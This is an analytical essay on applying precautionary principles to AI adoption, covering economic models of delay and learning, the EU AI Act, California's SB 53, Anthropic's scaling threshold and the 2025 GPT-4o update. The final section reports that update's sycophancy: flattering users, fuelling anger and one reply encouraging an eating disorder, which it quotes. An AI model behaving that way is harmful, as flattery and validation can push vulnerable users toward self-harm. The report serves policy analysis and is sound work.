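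Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they risk. Those that risk little can adopt while *μ* is still fairly high. If a disaster strikes before the others adopt, they can still avoid the damage. Adoption also tends to speed up. When *μ* falls from 4 percent to 2, sectors that risk roughly twice as much damage can adopt, although the drop is only two percentage points.

### Forty years, or almost sixty

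In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old and new technologies start out equally good. The old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The initial chance of harm is set at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms.

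Acemoglu and Lensman found that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Solving their condition for particular sectors gives these dates:

| Sector | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Least damage | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Median damage | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Most damage | Year 43 | Year 59 |

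For the median sector in year 35, the slower-growing technology produces about 23 percent more than the old one. The chance of harm has fallen to about 4 percent, and the expected loss from getting stuck is also about 23 percent of a year's output.

The faster-growing technology should arrive earlier in the safest sectors, where its growing advantage matters most, and later in the others. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a sector that can't stop using a fast-growing technology suffers more each year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, total future damage is about 71 times this year's with the slower technology and 500 times with the faster one. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

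The figure of 500 is high because 3.8 percent is very close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the same condition would give full adoption after about 36 years with the slower technology and 32 with the faster one, reversing the order. The general result also holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where the new technology would still produce more than it destroyed, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameter values, and their 40 and 60 years are better taken as illustrations than as advice.

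In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the rest of the damage would correct this, but the government would need a separate rate for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman's simpler remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in the other sectors choose freely.

### Harms that show only in use

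In the model, a disaster can reveal the harm even if no sector has adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The economist Joshua Gans thinks the choice between delay and deployment depends on this assumption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before real use. A pause is worthwhile only if people learn something during it, and they may not learn about harms like these.

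Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made the point with a two-period model. Suppose full use of an AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the AI is harmful, also does damage of 5. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Let *μ* again be the chance of harm. If nobody can learn anything, full use has an expected value of 1 − 5*μ* per period, so society should adopt the AI if *μ* is below 0.20.

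Now suppose that people can learn from use. If a share *x* of potential users adopt a harmful AI in the first period, the harm comes to light with probability *x*, so full adoption always reveals it. If adoption is also reversible, everyone can then stop. The first period is still worth 1 − 5*μ*, but the second is worth 1 if the AI is harmless and 0 if it isn't. The total is

(1 − 5*μ*) + 0.9(1 − *μ*) = 1.9 − 5.9*μ*,

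which is positive if *μ* is below about 0.32. At a 25 percent chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose 0.25 in the first period and gain 0.675 from the second. Adopting halfway is never best, because the chance of discovering the harm rises in proportion to the number of users.

If adoption is irreversible, everyone who adopts in the first period must continue in the second. There are three possibilities for the second period:

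- The AI is harmless, with probability 1 − *μ*. Everyone uses it, for a gain of 1.
- It is harmful and nobody has noticed, with probability *μ*(1 − *x*). Everyone uses it, for a net loss of 4.
- It is harmful and people know, with probability *μx*. Only the early adopters use it, for a net loss of 4*x*.

Adding the first period gives

*x*(1 − 5*μ*) + 0.9[(1 − *μ*) − 4*μ*(1 − *x*) − 4*μx*²],

which simplifies to

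(*x* + 0.9)(1 − 5*μ*) + 3.6*μx*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero if nobody adopts, because nobody learns anything, and also zero if everybody does, because it is then too late to use the knowledge. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share of early adopters:

*x* = 1/2 + (1 − 5*μ*)/(7.2*μ*).

This is 1 or more, meaning full adoption, if *μ* is at most about 0.12, and exactly one half if *μ* is 0.20. Above 0.20, society must also compare partial adoption with never using the AI, which is worth 0. Partial adoption remains better until *μ* reaches about 0.23, where the best share is about 41 percent. Beyond that point, the best share drops to zero.

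| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts |
| 15% | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts | 73% adopt |
| 22% | Nobody adopts | Everyone adopts | 44% adopt |
| 30% | Nobody adopts | Everyone adopts | Nobody adopts |
| 40% | Nobody adopts | Nobody adopts | Nobody adopts |

(Gans's draft of January 2024 prints formulas that would put the limit for reversible adoption at 0.46 and the limit for partial adoption at 0.27. By the draft's own payoffs, adopting at those chances of harm loses more than it gains.)

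When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic society more cautious (for example, at 15 percent) and a pessimistic one less cautious (for example, at 22 percent). At 30 percent, whether to launch the AI depends only on whether people can withdraw it. Gans (2025), the published version, likewise concludes in its abstract that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is potentially reversible.

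### When a laboratory is good enough

Gans uses the term "lab learning" for evidence that arrives without real-world use. If a perfect laboratory test were available, a society facing a 25 percent chance of harm should wait for it. Waiting would be worth 0.675, compared with 0.425 for deploying the AI reversibly, because society would avoid the damage in the first period and still get the benefit of a harmless AI in the second. With these numbers, waiting is better even with an imperfect test, if it would catch more than about 72 percent of harmful systems.

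The two sides therefore disagree less about precaution than about how well tests work, which varies from one harm to another. Gans thinks laboratory results carry over well for products such as drugs and building materials, but badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. An AI that writes essays makes it harder to assess students, which could demotivate them, but over several years it might also give them a personal tutor. Laboratory tests can measure the quality of the essays but not how a school will change once every student has the AI.

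Before society knows whether harms will occur, it can also make them easier to undo. One of Gans's examples is a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can change. If AI later produced large numbers of forged photographs and documents, historians could check them against the library. He also suggests funding research on alternative kinds of AI, so that society has something to switch to.

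Some technologies have been hard to give up because there was no alternative. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, contrasts the light-water nuclear reactor with leaded petrol, which governments replaced with unleaded. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer and were cheaper to run at first, but the United States chose light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies followed, and the rival designs fell behind. A regulator with the legal power to withdraw a dominant AI system may face the same difficulty, because users will have nothing comparable to go back to.

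In the same paper, however, Gans finds that it can be better to put more resources into the leading technology than into research on alternatives, so that the technology's benefits outweigh its harms if harms appear. That would protect society from a modest harm but make the technology even harder to abandon.

### Trials on a few people

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary, recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, but Gans's two-period model doesn't support this very well. When adoption is reversible, the best choice in the model is to launch the AI for everyone or for nobody. When it is irreversible, the smallest worthwhile launch in the example reaches 41 percent of users. This is because the chance of finding a harm in the model rises in proportion to use, whereas in practice the first thousand users usually reveal much more than the next thousand.

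Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that small trials are more informative than this. In one version of their model, the chance that a trial settles the question is the square root of the share of people who take part, so a trial on 1 percent of the population has a 10 percent chance. With Gans's payoffs and a 50 percent chance of harm, a reversible launch for everyone would not be worthwhile, but a trial on about 2 percent of people would be. The trial's expected net harm would be 0.034, and its 15 percent chance of settling the question would be worth about 0.068. The model leaves out the fixed cost of running a trial, and even a small fixed cost could cancel this gain.

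*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to delay a deployment that they can't reverse, but it can also make a pilot more valuable if the pilot's possible losses are limited. The common view that uncertainty slows adoption is therefore incomplete.

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, people often doubted that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group before any wider deployment. Other developers have expressed more confidence in learning from ordinary use. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to address long-term risks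 is to "ship product and learn".

Developers may choose trials that are too large, because they tend to be optimistic and other people suffer most of the harm. Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues object that a developer who expects no harm also expects to pay nothing, so liability does little to change its behavior. They propose that the regulator either allow a full release or require a trial on a limited group, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. This approach doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs, but it does require that the regulator be able to withdraw the system. In their model, a trial of something irreversible has no value.

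### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it. People learn about the technology's effects both by expanding it and by waiting, but expanding it may lock in a dangerous technology, and waiting delays the benefits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show how a regulator should limit a company that knows at least as much as the regulator and cares more about success than about harm to others. The regulator should work out how far it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and make that the limit for the current period. It then sets the next limit as evidence arrives. The company may always go more slowly. Because the company is keener on the technology than society is, it has probably learned something discouraging if it holds back, and society gains from its restraint.

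This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee over what the company might know and want. It differs from maximin because the regulator still uses ordinary averages to judge the technology, and therefore needs a probability of harm to calculate the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where real limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also comment on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Writing in June 2026, they consider the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling. But on Sunstein's view of options, those outcomes alone wouldn't have made a pause a mistake. Even if Koh and Sanguanmoo are right about them, those three years provide little evidence about harms that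 take longer to appear or that only more capable systems could cause.

### Harms that people can't learn from in time

Gans's planner loses at most 4 in the first period (the damage of 5 minus the benefit of 1) and can still act in the second. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left in the second period to use what the deployment had revealed. Both Gans and the journal's summary limit the argument mainly to less extreme harms, such as job losses and misinformation.

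Researchers who design learning algorithms face the same problem on a smaller scale. A standard approach is to try uncertain actions because they may turn out well. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that this approach assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. A self-driving car can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Plaut's algorithm may decline to act, and it experiments only when it can guarantee that an error wouldn't be catastrophic. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the algorithm asks a human mentor in unfamiliar situations and gradually needs less help. Both methods require someone to know in advance which situations are unfamiliar or who can handle them. That may be feasible for a surgical robot with a doctor standing by, but nobody has managed a system far more capable than people.

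A period without visible harm can be misleading when harms are slow or hidden. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, twenty years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of harm from 20 percent to about 8. If the harm took forty years to appear, as mesothelioma did on average, those twenty years would be no evidence and the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Gans's result weakens in the same way. If full use revealed a harm only half the time, the limit for reversible adoption would fall from 0.32 to about 0.25, and if it never did, the limit would return to 0.20.

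Withdrawing a product also doesn't help if the danger comes from building it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies whose research might permanently end the profits of both. The risk in their model comes from developing the technology, not from using it, as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. The companies can avoid all further risk by stopping research, and they can keep what they have already built. Making a launch reversible would not reduce this risk, and income from the launch might pay for more research.

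### Rivals

In Gans's two-period model, a single planner chooses for everyone, whereas an AI company that waits for evidence may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Li Gan (not to be confused with Joshua Gans), an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to calculate how much this competition matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three labs taking AI from automating the work of software engineers to surpassing the best human experts. A lab that goes faster improves its chance of leading the market but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe.

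The three labs finish in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under the common rule that is best for them together. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with racing and about 4 percent under the common rule. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project. Both are judgments, not findings, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. A lab that would accept a long trial period for everyone may therefore be unwilling to adopt one alone.

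Rival companies sometimes hold back instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance their technology while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the technology gets too far ahead of safety, both face a common disaster. The companies always race when the risk of disaster is low, safety improves slowly, and current profits are small. When the risk is high, safety improves quickly, and current profits are large, the only stable outcome is for both to hold back. Cooperation becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, which is a reason to require companies to disclose what they have built.

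A rival can also limit how long a country can wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a regulator that wants to keep the monthly chance of losing control of AI to about 1 percent, but expects a rival to catch up if development is more than a year late. The most capable model's danger starts at 57 times that ceiling. Even if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety research, it needs about 17 months to get below the ceiling. Normal development takes 18 months, so a year's delay gives the lab 30 months in total.

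That looks like enough time, but if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, those 17 months would become more than 34. No schedule could then meet both the ceiling and the deadline, so the regulator would have to accept more risk or let the rival catch up. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the regulator would have to set the rule without knowing whether a lab could comply.

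## Where do AI laws and company policies already apply precaution?

Legislators and companies have had to write rules without waiting for such measurements. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls their problem an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. According to the 2026 edition, policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition, in January 2025, described two ways to ease this dilemma. A rule can state in advance which evidence will trigger which measures, or it can require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

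Both ideas now appear in laws, policies or proposals. Here are four examples, divided into the three parts of a precautionary principle:

| | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Large effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely | Training above a set amount of computing, or a finding that the model is equally capable | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, with possible withdrawal |
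| California's SB 53 | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A "foreseeable and material" risk | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Harms up to human extinction | None, because the ban comes first | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research | Loss of human control over AI development (implied) | A doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected | Monitoring, security, alignment tests and public reports |

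### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It bans uses in the highest tier and adds no new duties for those in the lowest, where most uses fall. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the bans as precaution and the duties on the "high-risk" tier as proportionality. The high-risk tier includes software that screens job applications or helps run a power grid. Makers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and they shouldn't deploy a system if the best available measures can't achieve this.

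The bans cover practices such as social scoring and the indiscriminate collection of facial images for recognition databases. They don't seem especially precautionary, because legislators weren't responding to unsettled science. As Teichmann also explains, they thought the practices violated values such as dignity and privacy, and more research would be unlikely to change that judgment.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are closer to precaution. A company whose model poses a "systemic risk" must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the company can argue that its model is an exception. These duties can therefore apply without evidence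 that a particular model is dangerous. Regulators treat the amount of computing as a warning sign, much as the European Environment Agency suggested treating a chemical's persistence in the environment.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce it. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. So the Act requires little evidence of risk before a company must test a model, and usually more before the Commission can intervene. This is sensible if the model's effects are reversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

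### California's two bills

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines the harm it covers much more exactly. The harm must reach a set number of casualties or amount of damage, and it must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

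Requiring a single incident excludes slow harms, however large. Asbestos, which killed people one at a time over decades, would not have met this requirement, and a language model that made a generation of students worse at mathematics would not meet it either.

The law mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk or let officials block a release. In this respect it resembles the requirement that American agencies write environmental impact statements before building roads.

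An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required more, according to the provisions quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). Developers would have needed the ability to shut down a covered model completely before they trained it. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent this. Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of conduct with little human oversight.

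An official analysis of California's SB 1047 described its target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that it would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A later bill, SB 53, kept the focus on catastrophe but dropped the shutdown requirement.

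### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI.

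The ban would reverse the burden of proof, as the Wingspread statement does, but it also specifies how much proof is needed. Developers would need enough evidence to persuade most of the relevant scientists, which is a demanding standard but less than certainty. The ban covers development as well as release, so it also addresses dangers that arise while a company is building a system.

It is unclear how anyone could meet the standard. Scientists can test today's models, but the results may be weak evidence about a far more capable system, and a ban on building one would prevent scientists from getting the most direct evidence. Theory and work on weaker systems might be enough. If they weren't, the ban would be permanent in practice, even though it was written as a temporary one. Public support is a separate requirement, closer to Häggström's demand for consent, and more evidence wouldn't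 necessarily satisfy it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold that depends on how fast AI is improving. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that it can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

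Under this second route, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. On November 10, 2026, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had reported that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both can be true, since the report assesses a single model and the prospectus assesses where the company's research is heading.

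Allowing precaution to be based on expectations helps when evidence arrives late, as it always did with asbestos exposure. Benchmark scores also reflect past research, though the delay is months rather than decades. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason why a delay of months could matter. A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it and on the quality of its algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Suppose also that improvement in algorithms is proportional to

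√(research labour × computing for experiments).

If computing stays the same, labour must then become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a company that waits to observe a doubling will by then have changed its research far more than the doubling suggests.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had already met the threshold by observation. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis,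 and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Opinions were also divided on whether it had been crossed by an earlier date, July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met by then. An observed doubling is evidently hard to establish,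 and the word "expect" allowed Anthropic to act without settling the argument.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because the company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying the information could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could increase the danger. But the public then has to rely on the company's judgment, which has needed correcting before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

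Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plans include recording all critical AI development, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems, testing whether its models have harmful goals, and publishing reports for outside review. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug-bounty programs. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on October 6, a month before announcing it had met the threshold.

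The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concludes from the original prospectus that the company won't slow down by itself. Gan's model of competing labs would predict this. A lenient knowledge condition is easy to accept when the remedy demands little, because a false alarm then does little harm. But if the danger is real, better records may not be enough to contain it.

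### A duty under the right to life

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments are already legally obliged to do more. They contend that, under the Rio wording, alarm among leading AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so disagreement about the risk of extinction does not excuse inaction. They also argue that precaution now extends beyond the environment, since treaties on chemicals and food safety use it and European courts apply it to health and consumer safety. They acknowledge contrary authority, including a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that considered the principle's general legal status unresolved.

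Even if the precautionary principle applies to AI, it might only permit governments to act, not require them to. That permission would still be useful to a country facing a trade complaint over its restrictions on AI products. In a dispute over asbestos, World Trade Organization judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

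Druzin and colleagues use the right to life to turn permission into a duty. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but they require states to protect people from threats that others create. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights held that for this duty to apply, there had to be a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. If that test applied, the risk of human extinction from AI would probably fail it.

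But courts and monitoring bodies have used broader tests for other dangers. The United Nations Human Rights Committee's test covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in 2022 the committee considered deaths that rising seas might cause 10 to 15 years later. The European Court of Human Rights has found a duty to guard against possible deaths from a waste site and a reservoir. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has explicitly required precaution to protect life from serious and irreversible environmental damage.

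This route avoids one weakness of precaution in international law. The International Court of Justice described precaution as a guide to interpreting other duties under the climate treaties, and here it would guide the interpretation of a well-established duty. People can also complain to existing human rights courts and committees.

The analogy with earlier cases is weaker because it is well known how a reservoir can drown people, whereas Druzin and colleagues themselves put human extinction from AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. A court could accept precaution when the likelihood or size of a known danger is uncertain, but still want better evidence that a danger exists at all.

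The duty's requirements are also fairly open. States would have to keep assessing the risks and set up a system of licensing and supervision, but they could choose the details. At one point Druzin and colleagues go much further, arguing that nobody should sell AI products until developers fully understand the products' possible adverse effects. Taken literally, this demand would keep nearly every current model off the market. It also has little support in the cases, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof.

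Critics who say that regulation would sacrifice AI's benefits to guard against a remote risk often cite Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein recommends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in the same book for potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can assign. For such risks, he supported a large margin of safety and asked regulators to choose the cheapest effective means, without requiring them to show first that the benefits exceeded the costs.

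This account of Sunstein is fair, and it shows that his critique doesn't rule out regulating AI for catastrophic risk. But he also insisted that officials consider the dangers of a precaution. Invoking the right to life doesn't remove the need to do so, because AI may save lives too. Druzin and colleagues mention that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example against disease outbreaks. A government that delayed a medical AI might therefore be held responsible for deaths the AI could have prevented.

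### The innovation principle

Some critics would start from the opposite presumption, that most new technologies benefit society and pose only modest risks. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin defended this "innovation principle" in a 2019 report for ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, arguing that governments should encourage new technologies and add safeguards where necessary. They listed ten ways they believed precaution harms AI, including slower development, higher prices, less economic growth and a weaker position against China.

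Several of the ten overlap, and most are losses from delay that a country could later make up. The report also uses a strong definition of precaution, under which governments should restrict a technology until its developers prove it won't do harm. That definition fits the superintelligence statement reasonably well, but not SB 53 or Anthropic's threshold. Presuming that risks are modest may suit most products, but it gives little guidance about the few whose risks might not be.

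The legal scholar John McGinnis makes a more direct argument for waiting, which Druzin and colleagues also discuss. He thinks governments should postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more, because AI's benefits are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. Under Rio's wording, the lack of consensus alone would not justify waiting. Together, the two reasons make an ordinary claim about costs, and its strength depends on whether regulators would learn enough before it was too late to act.

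The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that precautionary risk management suits older AI systems better than language models. A regulator can classify a credit-scoring program by its purpose, test it and monitor it after release, much as drug regulators do with a new medicine. A language model can write a poem or a computer virus, and nobody can list all of its uses in advance. The Institute therefore prefers rules for particular applications to general rules for AI.

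This is a good objection to sorting models by intended use, but a weaker one to the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which depend on a model's capabilities. Rules for particular applications also would not cover dangers that arise before a model has any customers, including the one Anthropic's threshold is meant to address.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a working paper from Lancaster University, argues that weak versions of the two principles are compatible. Both require a regulator to consider the expected loss from wrongly stopping a safe technology as well as the expected loss from wrongly allowing a harmful one. The regulator bans the technology if the loss from wrongly stopping it is small relative to the loss from wrongly allowing it, approves it if that loss is relatively large, and otherwise waits and monitors.

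Suppose a tool has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If safe, it would bring a benefit of 10, so the expected loss from mistakenly banning it is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If harmful, it would do damage of 50, so the expected loss from mistakenly approving it is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1.8. A regulator who bans tools with a ratio below 0.5 and approves those with a ratio above 2 would wait and monitor this one. If the damage were 500, the ratio would be 0.18 and the regulator would ban the tool.

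The two principles lead to the same result here because both have become forms of cost-benefit analysis, so a regulator needs at least a rough probability of harm to apply either.

The paper suggests using regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited length and size like those Guerreiro and colleagues propose. A sandbox would reveal much less about the danger that concerns Anthropic, which comes from a company using models to build better ones in its own laboratories.

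## What does each version advise on four AI deployment decisions?

A sandbox helps only if somebody can still reverse the decision when the trial ends. A company can usually undo an update to a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. A public agency that replaces its caseworkers with software falls somewhere in between, as does an AI laboratory that lets its models speed up its research until people can no longer keep up.

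Five precautionary principles lead to different advice on these decisions: the Rio wording, the stricter Wingspread wording, Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle, maximin under Gardiner's conditions, and Steel's proportional version, which calls for the least burdensome consistent precaution that meets a safety target. Rio and Wingspread were written with pollution in mind, so applying either to software requires a broad reading of "damage" and "harm".

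The advice can fall between approval and refusal. In the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, an imaginary regulator with modern scientific knowledge must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Refusing would have prevented global warming, but also the escape from general scarcity. The regulator could instead allow engines and review their effects periodically, or begin with small pilots. But a pilot of a few engines would not have shown the effect on the climate, so small trials are best for harms that also appear on a small scale.

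### A chatbot update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

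OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a fuller account, it blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

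Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to launch.

Waiting would have done very little harm, since users would have kept the old model for another week or two. A test for sycophancy might have revealed most of what the launch did. Withdrawing the new model was easy because OpenAI still had the old one, but it couldn't undo conversations that had already happened. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for encouragement and got the reply "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Someone with a real eating disorder could have acted on a reply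 like that before Monday.

Rio offers little help here, because OpenAI launched the update on the grounds that most of its evidence was favourable, not that harm was less than fully certain. Wingspread would have required more, including evidence that the update was safe for users' health and an open decision process. OpenAI hadn't even announced the update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle. But a strict reading of Wingspread would also have delayed Sunday night's new instructions, which staff released quickly to reduce the harm.

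Maximin doesn't settle the matter either. Both the old model and the new one might encourage a vulnerable person to commit suicide, so their worst cases are equally bad, and maximin ignores which is more likely. Steel's version would recommend a short delay and a targeted test, because the testers' misgivings are enough to justify them and delaying a personality update for a week threatens nobody. OpenAI has since adopted a similar policy, under which such misgivings can block a launch even when the quantitative results are good.

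The irreversible-harm principle should support giving up only a little to keep the choice open, because most of the decision is reversible. OpenAI could keep the old version ready and release the new one in stages. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Suppose an update would seriously harm one user in a million. A full launch would harm about 500 people and a launch to 1 percent of users about five, but five cases among five million users would also be easier to miss.

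OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first, but it measured whether people liked the replies. That was a poor way to detect the fault, because the fault was that the replies were too pleasing. A staged release is meant to provide information about harm, and it does so only if someone measures the right harm.

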